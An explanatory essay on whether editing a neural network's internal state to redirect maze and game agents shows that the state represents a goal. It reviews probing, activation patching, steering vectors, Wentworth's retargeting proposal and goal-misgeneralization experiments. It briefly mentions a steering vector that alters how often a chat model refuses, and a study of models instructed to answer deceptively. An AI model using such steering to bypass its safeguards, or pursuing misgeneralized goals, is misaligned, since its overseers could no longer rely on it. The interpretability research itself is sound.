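# Does redirecting an agent by editing its internal state show that the state represents a goal?

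## How an intervention could show that a network has a goal

In research on artificial neural networks, an intervention is a change that a researcher makes to a network's internal state while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Since 2023, researchers have used interventions to redirect maze-solving and game-playing agents, occasionally by altering just one number inside the agent. Some of them have concluded that the numbers they altered represent the agent's goal. Changing an agent's goal can change where it goes, but so can changing its information about where things are or directly changing its movements. For example, a traveller might walk down a different street because he has decided to skip the train, because he is wrong about where the station is, or because someone has pushed him.

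In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to "some favored set of outcomes". *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to organise purposeful behaviour. On either definition, a goal concerns an outcome, and how to reach that outcome depends on the agent's other information. A place where the agent regularly ends up is therefore not necessarily its goal.

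### Reading a network's internal state

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the unlabeled numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they vary with the input. A policy network is a neural network that controls an agent. It takes in an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each available action, such as a step left. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a maze agent by editing just one of the 32,768 activations at one point in its network.

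Researchers can test whether a network's activations contain information about some property of the input by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes Wh + b, where h is the list of activations at some layer and W and b are numbers that the researchers fit to labelled examples. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

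A successful probe is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. A flexible probe can fit accidental patterns, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, want researchers to train the same probe on random labels too and report how much better it does on the real ones. Even a sound probe may find information that the network is only passing along. The 2023 post *High level interpretability* describes probes that located the cheese in pictures of mazes and beat their baseline even on a network with random weights. That network had never been trained, so it had no goal to find, but its layers passed along enough of the picture for the probes to locate the cheese.

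Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the trouble to a disconnect between the probe and the original model. Researchers train the probe separately, and its accuracy does not depend on what the network's later layers do with the activations, which may be nothing. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things that the word "representation" tends to blur: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the task, whether it is in a format that the rest of the system could use, and whether the rest of the system does use it. A rat looking for food in a maze may have detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a usable format, that makes no difference to where the rat goes. A probe can show whether the information is there and give some evidence about whether its format is usable. To find out whether the network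 uses the information, researchers have to change the state and see what happens.

### Changing it

Activation patching, also called resampling, is the most direct way to test whether a network uses particular activations. The researcher runs the network on one input and records some of its activations, then runs it on a second input and replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. The rest of the second run proceeds normally. If M is a number that summarises the output, such as the score for "left" minus the score for "right", the effect of the patch is M without the patch minus M with it. If the patch moves the output towards that of the first run, this is evidence that the network uses the patched activations.

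Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patching on the same network and got different results. They trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. In its last layers, probes could recover the total count from the activations for a single shape with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but when Huang and Chang patched the activations for one shape from a two-shape picture into the run on a one-shape picture, the answer changed from 1 to 2.

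In language models too, information that a probe can read may have little or no effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness and split the model's activations into thousands of component features. When they removed features that weighed heavily in the probe but that the output was not especially sensitive to, 6% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing equally small sets of features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped 13%, removing larger sets of this kind flipped up to 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a probe could read from a language model whether a story put an action in a sympathetic light, but this information had no causal effect on the model's moral verdict until further training connected the two. So a network can contain a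 readable state that it doesn't use, and training can later give that state a use without having to create it.

The third tool, the steering vector, is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length), α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the edit, and h' is the altered list that the rest of the network uses. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Researchers have computed a vector this way from requests that a chat model refuses and requests that it answers, and steering with it strongly changes how often the model refuses.

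Patching inserts a state that the network produced for some other input. Steering can push the network into a state that no input would produce, and the effects of such a state may reveal little about how the network normally works. Barez and colleagues also warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and they advise treating successful steering only as evidence of causal influence. A failed intervention can also mislead, because if a network holds the same information in several places, erasing one copy may change nothing even though the network was using it.

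### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

Wentworth (2022) was early to suggest giving an AI system a new goal by editing its internals. His blog post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, was about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He thought many alignment proposals were overcomplicated, and that researchers with very good tools for understanding a network's internals could skip them and "just retarget the search".

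The plan rests on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis: roughly, that different learning systems converge on the same high-level concepts. The AI would therefore have an internal concept of something worth aiming it at, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, which finds ways to reach whatever target it is given. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search*, compares this process to a route-finding algorithm, which accepts any start and end point on a map. Researchers would then find the concept and the search process, and rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

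Wentworth himself acknowledged that the target would probably have to be composed in the AI's own internal vocabulary, not just picked from a list, that the retargeting might have to be repeated throughout training, and that he did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed the assumption about search. Shah argued that exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, so a trained system may well consider only a handful of plans, and whatever generates those plans would then largely determine which one it chooses. That part could be full of shortcuts that suit only one goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules of thumb for judging a move are about winning and would not help if someone reset it to keep as many pawns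 as possible. Wentworth replied that many good shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal, as straight-line distance does for every pair of points in a maze.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether one could easily retarget an adult human, given full understanding of the brain and the power to edit it. Shah expected not, while Wentworth basically expected so. If Shah is right, even agents that certainly have goals can be hard to redirect this way, so a failure to redirect an agent is poor evidence that it has no goal.

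### The redirection criterion

Wentworth started from a system with a replaceable goal and predicted that replacing the goal would redirect the system. Experiments on agents often infer a goal from redirection instead. Mini and colleagues, whose first write-up links to Wentworth's post, partially redirected their agent and took this as support for the claim that its network contains "retargetable goal representations". This inference is riskier than Wentworth's prediction because it requires ruling out anything else that would have produced the same redirection.

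The inference relies on the redirection criterion. Under this criterion, an internal state S represents an agent's goal if two conditions hold. First, a fixed rule gives a value of S for each target in some range. Second, whenever a researcher sets S to the value for a target and lets everything else run, the agent heads for that target, whichever of a range of situations it is in.

The rule for choosing the edit has to be fixed in advance. If researchers can look at each new maze and work out which edit will bring the agent to g, they are doing the navigating, and almost any state that influences movement can be used to steer it there.

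It is still unclear how wide a range of targets an edit must be able to reach. Making an agent turn left or right at a junction is a much smaller achievement than sending it to any square the experimenter names. Partial success is also common, and the criterion sets no pass mark. Even a perfect score would not show what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate this with a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might be to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems stronger than the example supports, since an experimenter can rule out some candidates by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. But an edit that sends an agent to a particular square is still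 compatible with several different goals.

The range of situations in which the edit works matters at least as much. An edit that works in one maze from one starting point may only have made the agent more likely to go up than left at the first fork. That explanation is much harder to defend if the edit still leads the agent to the same target from a different start, or after the walls are shifted so that the route begins with a different step.

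Editing a state that does not represent a goal can also redirect an agent. If an agent always goes to the cheese, changing its internal record of where the cheese is will send it somewhere new without changing its goal. Editing a stored plan, a series of steps already worked out, could also redirect it. *High level interpretability* faces this problem. It defines an objective as the criterion by which an agent selects actions that lead to its target outcome, and it counts the target's current location as part of that criterion. It then concedes that the properties it has listed so far cannot distinguish objectives from other things that affect the choice of action, such as information about the world.

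### Descriptive states, directive states and levers

Philosophers distinguish descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does (Ward 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*). Perceptions are the standard example of the first kind, and desires and intentions of the second. A goal is also directive. When such states have content, they go wrong in different ways. The belief that there is cheese in the kitchen is false if the kitchen is empty, whereas a desire for cheese can be unsatisfied but not false.

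A state can have both labels, and Ward thinks this is right because some states both describe the world and direct behavior. If a set of activations tracks the cheese and also drives the agent's steps, editing it changes both functions, and the agent's new route does not show which change caused it.

Nor does a directive state have to represent anything. A doorstop shapes what a door does, but, as William Ramsey remarked in a passage that Ward cites, it does not represent the content "stop moving here". A state that changes behaviour predictably when someone edits it, but that does not stand for any outcome, can be called a lever. (Ward's own term "trigger" is narrower, and covers states that reliably bring about one specific behaviour.)

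The steering wheel of a car is an everyday example of a lever. Turning it reliably changes where the car goes, by an amount that depends on how far it is turned, but the wheel's angle need not represent a destination. Whether the wheel meets the redirection criterion depends on the range of targets and starting points the experimenter picks. It passes in nearly every situation if the targets are "left" and "right". It also passes if the targets are the church and the supermarket, so long as every trial starts at the same fork in the road. It fails if the trials start from different streets, because no single angle leads to the church from everywhere. The destination setting of a self-driving car would still pass, since the same entry produces a left turn out of one street and a right turn out of another. Ward's test for directive representation builds on this kind of independence from any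 particular behaviour, which she calls decouplability.

A part that controls behaviour without representing a goal is harder to recognise in a network than in a car, where the steering wheel is an obvious example. Tiwari and colleagues gave a model instructions to answer deceptively, then removed 16 of the features that mattered both to their probe and to the model. This changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The edit pushed answers in one direction regardless of the facts and did not make the model more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues say the features carry evidence for "True", which would make them descriptive. But the features might only make the model favour one word over the other. The number of changed answers is consistent with both explanations, and neither involves a goal.

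## A maze agent redirected by editing one activation

As far as they knew, Mini and colleagues were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network, and several later attempts to redirect agents build on their experiment. They chose an agent that others had trained, which was good at getting through mazes but sometimes walked past the cheese it had been rewarded for reaching in training.

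### Training with the cheese in one corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. The network controls a mouse in a maze and receives a reward of 10 when the mouse reaches the cheese. At each step, it takes in a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture. It has no memory, so its output depends only on the current picture.

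The walls differed across 100,000 training mazes, but in the version Mini and colleagues chose, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner therefore took nearly the same moves, so training did little to distinguish the two. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes, goes towards the top-right corner in others, and occasionally ends up at neither.

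Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a situation unlike its training keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The mouse that heads for the corner can still find its way through mazes it has never seen. If it had got stuck or wandered about, that would have been a capability failure. Another of their agents learnt a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They then made the end wall passable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This suggests that it had learnt to move right rather than to reach the wall.

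Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path an agent takes. One term, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path averaged over many possible agents, each pursuing some reward. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over "devices", which follow a rule without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the paths taken,

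p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else. The definition depends only on behaviour, so the mouse could meet it whether or not any state in its network represents the corner or the cheese.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained versions of the maze agent with the cheese placed in larger and larger regions. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, though they kept using location as a stand-in until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies prevention with a rebuilt version of the set-up, "Cheese in the Corner", which moves the usual corner to the top left. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation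 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young study more broadly how such tendencies form, using over 100 sequences of training tasks. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise, and that goals learnt early can persist and influence later ones.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues first asked whether the mouse's choice was predictable. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the roughly 5,200 that had the cheese outside the top-right block and contained a decision square, the fork where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate.

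They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The regression was 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

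The greater any of the three distances was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most for prediction. Dropping it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others left accuracy above 81%. The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is odd, because a mouse that planned the quickest route would consider the number of steps to the cheese instead. Mini and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance does affect the choice, but they are less sure of this than of the effect of steps. In 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, more steps and a greater distance from the corner always made the mouse less likely to get the cheese, but a greater straight-line distance from the fork did so in only nine.

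They conclude from this that the network has several "context-dependent" goals. The regression shows that the choice between cheese and corner is at least partly predictable, but a collection of reflexes, each triggered by some visible feature of the maze, could be just as predictable. They had to look inside the network to learn more about what produces the choice.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

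About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16×16 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers in all. Convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of a picture, so the numbers at the top left of a channel mostly depend on the top left of the maze.

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and picked out 11 channels in which a patch of activation visibly moved with it. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive near the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. Like a successful probe, this shows only that the channels carry information about the cheese's location.

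To find out whether the network uses it, they resampled the 11 channels in each of 200 mazes, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the location of the cheese, the effect of resampling should depend on where the cheese was in the other maze, not on where the walls were.

Resampling changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% would be below 100% even if the channels conveyed the cheese's location, because the new location often lies in the same direction from the fork as the old one, and the mouse sometimes ignores real cheese. The 11% should be close to zero if the channels convey only the cheese's location, but Mini and colleagues accept that other features of the maze also weakly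 influence the mouse through them.

A second version of the test measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities in 30 mazes, averaged over all open squares. As a control, it did the same for 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

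The location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But these channels also had a larger effect than the random ones when the cheese was in the same place, which the hypothesis does not predict. Mini and colleagues call the results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have happened to select channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. They also point out that the average cannot distinguish small changes all over the maze from large changes at a few important forks.

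Resampling gives good evidence that the network uses these channels, largely for information about where the cheese is. It is weaker evidence of where the mouse will end up, because a different action at one fork may not take the mouse to the new location. In most of the examples where the source maze had its cheese at the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right instead.

### Setting one activation to +5.5

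The experiment became well known for an edit in which Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They chose a target square, found the corresponding position in channel 55 by scaling the 25×25 maze grid down to the channel's 16×16 grid, and set the activation there to +5.5. Since the network has no memory, they had to repeat the edit at every step. In many mazes, the mouse passed by the real cheese and went to the targeted area.

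The rule for this edit depends only on the target's position, so it meets the redirection criterion's requirement that the rule be fixed in advance. The same edit has to make the mouse go up at one square, right at the next and perhaps left after that, depending on the walls. An edit that only pushed the mouse in one fixed direction could not do this. The mouse always started at the bottom left, which limits the range of situations, but the network has no memory, so every square along the way is in effect a new starting point.

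The size of the edit is less natural, since +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese, which is around 0.6. Mini and colleagues tried a range of values by hand on one maze and kept the one that worked best. As with steering vectors, the effect of such an unusual value may reveal little about how the network normally works, and resampling is better evidence of that.

### How they scored the edit

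To measure the edit's success over whole mazes, Mini and colleagues used what they call the normalized path probability. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If that path has n steps, and the network gives the correct action at each of them a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

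Suppose a square is three steps away and the correct actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance that the mouse walks straight there is their product, 0.36. The score is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Taking the root prevents distance alone from lowering the score. If every correct action has a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.7 whether the path has three steps or thirty.

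The score can be much higher or lower than the success rate, though the two are easy to confuse. If a mouse on a 20-step path makes 19 correct moves with certainty but takes the correct turn at the only fork just 1% of the time, it scores 0.79, although it walks straight to the target in only one attempt out of a hundred. A mouse that stays put half the time and otherwise moves correctly will always arrive eventually, but it scores only 0.5.

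Mini and colleagues removed the cheese for these tests to reduce variance. They then targeted every open square in turn and coloured each by its score, making a heatmap of where they could send the mouse. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. The difference compounds with every step, so a 20-step path is about four times as likely at 0.695 per step as at 0.647.

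Both averages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The unedited mouse already tends to walk from the bottom left to the top right, so squares along that route score highly without any edit, and the heatmaps show a band of high scores there. The paper's appendix defines the baseline as the same score for the unedited network, again with no cheese in the maze. The text doesn't give an average for this baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit.

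The appendix compares the edited and unedited scores by distance from the usual route, using an edit to seven channels that Mini and colleagues call "effective". The edited score is higher at every distance, by a factor that peaks at around 5 for squares near the route and then declines. So the edit makes the mouse more likely to go to the target wherever the target is, which the two averages alone could not show.

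### Why some squares were hard to target

The edited scores fall with distance from the usual route, from about 0.9 for squares on it to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and then level off at around 0.2. A mouse that picked one of the five actions at random would also score 0.2. For the most remote squares, the edit improves on the baseline only because the unedited mouse does worse than chance, since it strongly favors the other direction at some fork. Success also declines as mazes get larger.

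Much of the difficulty comes from the network's training. To reach a square far from the usual route, the mouse has to turn away from the top-right corner and keep going. Real cheese often fails to make it do this, and in the regression the mouse was more likely to ignore cheese that was further from the corner. An edit that works through the same later layers as real cheese should have the same weakness, and the edit to channel 55 appears to.

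In a follow-up study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined the pull towards the corner. When they removed the cheese from a maze, the network gave "up" a probability of over 80%. To test whether it just favoured going up, they built a maze in which the mouse could go up, or go left and get closer to the corner. It went left with a probability of 96%. This suggests that the mouse is drawn to a place and not just a direction, but they tested this on only one maze.

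*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a post about the same network that Mini and colleagues studied, found channels much nearer to the output that do push the mouse in particular directions. When the sum of the activations in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer is high, the mouse almost always goes up. Up is nearly always the right way to the cheese when the cheese is in its training region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in about 95% of the mazes where the sum is high, even though up is often wrong.

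The post's author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes that had the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. The simpler explanation is that the edit removed an upward push that was usually unhelpful in these mazes, rather than that it made the mouse keener on cheese. Channel 121 seems to push the mouse upwards rather than represent a goal. Channel 55 seems different, because the same edit to it can produce moves in any direction.

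The author also makes what they call a wild guess about why the mouse is drawn to the corner. It may have learnt to go there early in training and to find the cheese later, and training may have stopped before the older habit disappeared. Brown and Young found that early goals can persist, which makes the guess more plausible, but they studied agents trained on a sequence of tasks, and this mouse had only one.

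Even after accounting for the pull of the corner, placing real cheese on a square made the mouse more likely to go there than editing all 11 channels did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they did not find. Real cheese changes the network's input image, so it affects every mechanism that responds to cheese, whereas the edits directly change only the channels they had identified.

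Part of the reason may also be that the edits are unnatural. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activation in each channel, and one large number in an otherwise unchanged grid may imitate it poorly. Resampling, which copies in the full pattern from a maze with cheese on the target square, would help to separate these explanations, but Mini and colleagues did not score it this way.

### Redundant, distributed and retargetable

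Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". How well the edits work cannot show whether the channels represent a goal or a belief about where the cheese is. The three adjectives can be judged separately.

The evidence reasonably supports the word "redundant". Eleven channels track the same thing, and setting all of channel 55 to zero only slightly weakens the mouse's pursuit of cheese, which suggests that the network can get the information elsewhere. But the channels are not exact copies of one another. Mini and colleagues leave four of the 11 out of the set they call effective, and editing channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

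The evidence that the information is distributed is stronger. Editing all 11 channels redirected the agent more effectively than editing channel 55 alone, even when the single edit used a larger value, so the single edit's weakness alone doesn't explain the difference. Real cheese was more effective still. Both results make sense if the information is spread over many parts of the network, including some that nobody has identified.

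The word "retargetable" needs the most qualification. The edits raised the score at every distance from the usual route, which a push in one direction could not do. But they worked reliably only for squares on or near a route that the mouse already tended to take, and the most remote squares were no easier to reach than they would be by random movement. Mini and colleagues also tried steering vectors, with similarly mixed success. The edit to channel 55 fails the redirection criterion if that criterion covers every square in the maze. It comes much closer to passing if only squares near the usual route count, but the unedited mouse needs the least redirecting to reach those squares.

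It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other agents. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls the maze experiment the most relevant earlier work, but its steering vectors failed to redirect an agent in a more complex game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, reports more success with an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In this agent, the same channels respond to all four objects, and their activation level depends on the object.

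The thesis work tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, where it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time, even though the objects changed places between trials. The edit is crude because it adds the same number everywhere, regardless of where the green key is. It is also hard to predict which number will produce which target. In that layer, the red key never got above 52% and the gem was at 3%, while in an earlier layer an offset of 0.3 took the red key to 75%.

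The proposed explanation is that many activations are strongly negative at the start of a game and rise as the agent collects the keys. Adding a constant makes the network's state resemble a later stage, when the agent already has the blue key and is looking for the green one. If so, the agent changes direction because its state matches a later point in the same sequence, which doesn't require a new goal.

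The thesis also reports edits more like the one in channel 55, which set a single location in a channel to a chosen value. Most of those that worked needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they are weak evidence about how the agent ordinarily picks a target. Another edit, which stayed within the normal range, set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero and made the agent go to the remaining arm every time. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms when the objects swapped places, so this edit controlled where the agent went without selecting a particular object.

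## Whether the maze edits changed a goal or a belief about the cheese

When the edit to channel 55 sends the mouse to an empty square, the mouse may have a new goal of reaching that square, or it may still be seeking cheese and falsely believe the cheese is there. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Mini and colleagues' first post about the experiment, and asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation. The channel normally tracks the cheese's position, so the most obvious interpretation is that the edit changes the mouse's record of where the cheese is.

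The redirection criterion cannot distinguish a changed goal from a changed belief about where the cheese is. Suppose an agent seeks cheese and uses an internal map to find it. Researchers could send the agent to square x by changing what it seeks from cheese to square x, or by changing the map so that it shows the cheese at x. Either way, the agent would navigate to x from any starting point and around any arrangement of walls, so varying the start and the walls doesn't help rule out a false belief.

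Testing a wider range of targets, such as "the square furthest from the cheese", would help show whether an edit changed a goal or a belief. An experimenter could get a cheese-seeking mouse to that square by making it believe the cheese is there, but would have to work out which square to use in every new maze, which the criterion does not allow. An edit that made the mouse want to get away from cheese would work unchanged in every maze. The reader made a similar point that more capable agents have plans too complicated for any fixed change to their beliefs to reliably produce a whole class of behaviour, such as petting every cat in the environment.

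A member of the team replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation", they meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to an area of the maze, as long as that area is the cheese's location when the maze contains cheese. This usage is coherent, but it makes the claim that the edit retargeted a goal much weaker than it sounds, because the claim would be true even if the mouse were still looking for cheese.

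### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried edits that do not send the mouse to a chosen square, and these provide better evidence about what the network's states represent. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector that they call the cheese vector:

v_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

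Here A is the list of activations at the layer containing channel 55, m is the wall layout, c is the cheese's position, ∅ means no cheese, and s is the mouse's starting square. They then subtracted this same vector from the activations at every step, or added it to them.

While the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting the vector leaves exactly A(m, ∅, s), the activations the network would have had with no cheese in the maze. At that square, the edit is therefore equivalent to removing the cheese. This equivalence may not hold once the mouse moves, because the network's activations change and the vector does not.

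Mini and colleagues measured how subtracting or adding the cheese vector changed the probability of a step towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting it substantially reduced this probability, but adding it had no effect. As a control, they added random numbers of about the same size, which made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector therefore does something more specific than disrupting the network.

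Turner, who supervised the project, later tried the subtraction on other networks in the same series, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size. It worked on every network that ever made a detour to the cheese, except that the result was ambiguous for one that rarely did.

The subtraction could have made the mouse want the cheese less, or it could have hidden the cheese from the mouse. In many mazes, the edited mouse behaved just as the unedited mouse does when there is no cheese, which suggests that the edit hid the cheese. In a few mazes the two behaved differently, and Mini and colleagues call hiding an important but incomplete approximation of what the edit does.

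A more informative result is that a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze. This fits an edit that erases a mark at one location better than one that reduces the mouse's desire for cheese in general, which should work wherever the cheese is.

Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, suggested that if subtracting the vector hides the cheese, that also explains why adding it does nothing. Adding it would only strengthen the signal for cheese that the network already detects. A stronger desire for cheese should have made some difference, at least in mazes where the mouse usually prefers the corner.

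This argument is suggestive, but it has weaknesses. The later layers might not respond to increases in the signal above a certain level, whatever the signal represents. And in the network trained with cheese in a 6×6 region, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze, which Grietzer's explanation does not predict. Adding the vector in a maze with no cheese would be more informative. The mouse should go to c if the vector marks cheese there, but it would have no particular reason to go to c if the vector only makes it keener on cheese.

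The edit to channel 55 resembles this proposed test, since it inserts a cheese-like signal where there is no cheese. In another version, Mini and colleagues replaced every value in the channel instead of just one. The mouse was about as easy to redirect but slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the real cheese's signal. This makes sense if channel 55 contains signals for cheese and the original edit added a second one.

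### Opening a path to the corner

Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when a path leads all the way into the corner of the grid. Turner used this to construct the top-right vector. He altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher square at the top right, which gives a new layout m′, and took the difference:

v_top-right = A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

The main text of the paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its appendix gives them in this one.

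Tests at the decision squares of 100 mazes gave the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector:

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More corner-seeking | No reduction in corner-seeking |

Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, the vector changes a directive state.

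A reader of Turner's post proposed that the vector changes the mouse's perception of the maze instead. Suppose the mouse values a square with coordinates (x, y) at x + y, plus 10 if the cheese is there. Cheese at (6, 6) is then worth 22. If the best square the mouse can reach near the corner is (10, 10), which is worth 20, it goes for the cheese. If the vector makes it believe that it can reach (12, 12), which is worth 24, it heads for the corner. Its values are the same, but its belief about where the path leads has changed. This seems at least as plausible as a change of priority, because the two mazes used to compute the vector differ in where the path leads.

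The perceptual explanation can also account for the failed subtraction. If a maze has no path into the extreme corner, the network has no representation of such a path to remove. Another commenter replied that subtracting should still have an effect if the vector changes the attraction to the corner itself, and suggested trying a later layer, where the network is more likely to have turned information about paths into a preference. That may be hard with this method, because Turner had chosen the layer by subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the only one that looked interesting.

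Another, more mundane explanation is that many steps in the network replace negative numbers with zero, so once a signal has fallen to zero, subtracting more makes no difference. This would be true whether the signal represented a belief or a preference.

Top-right vectors often work in mazes with different walls. They could do this by changing a general desire or by marking a particular place, since the top-right corner is in roughly the same place in many mazes. When Turner took a vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse sometimes navigated competently to the middle of the larger maze. Small mazes fill only part of the grid, so the mouse may have been heading for where the small maze's corner had been.

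In at least some mazes, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other. The result suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner fairly independently, but it doesn't favour either interpretation. The edits should combine equally well whether they hide the cheese and create an imaginary path or weaken one desire and strengthen another.

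### One state that both describes and directs

The mouse may not have a separate goal and belief for the edits to change. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some simple representations are descriptive and directive at once. One of her examples is a hen's food call, which tells the chicks both that there is food here and that they should come and eat. The call leads directly to action, so the chicks do not have to combine a belief about the food with a desire to eat to work out what to do. Millikan regards such representations as more primitive than beliefs and desires, rather than as combinations of the two. A purely descriptive state is useful to an animal only if the animal can combine it with a goal, and pursuing a goal also requires facts about how to achieve it.

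On her account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if what it represents must be true for the user's response to succeed in the normal way. A thing's function is, roughly, what things of its kind have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about applying such theories to neural networks, suggests that an activation's function is what training optimised it to do.

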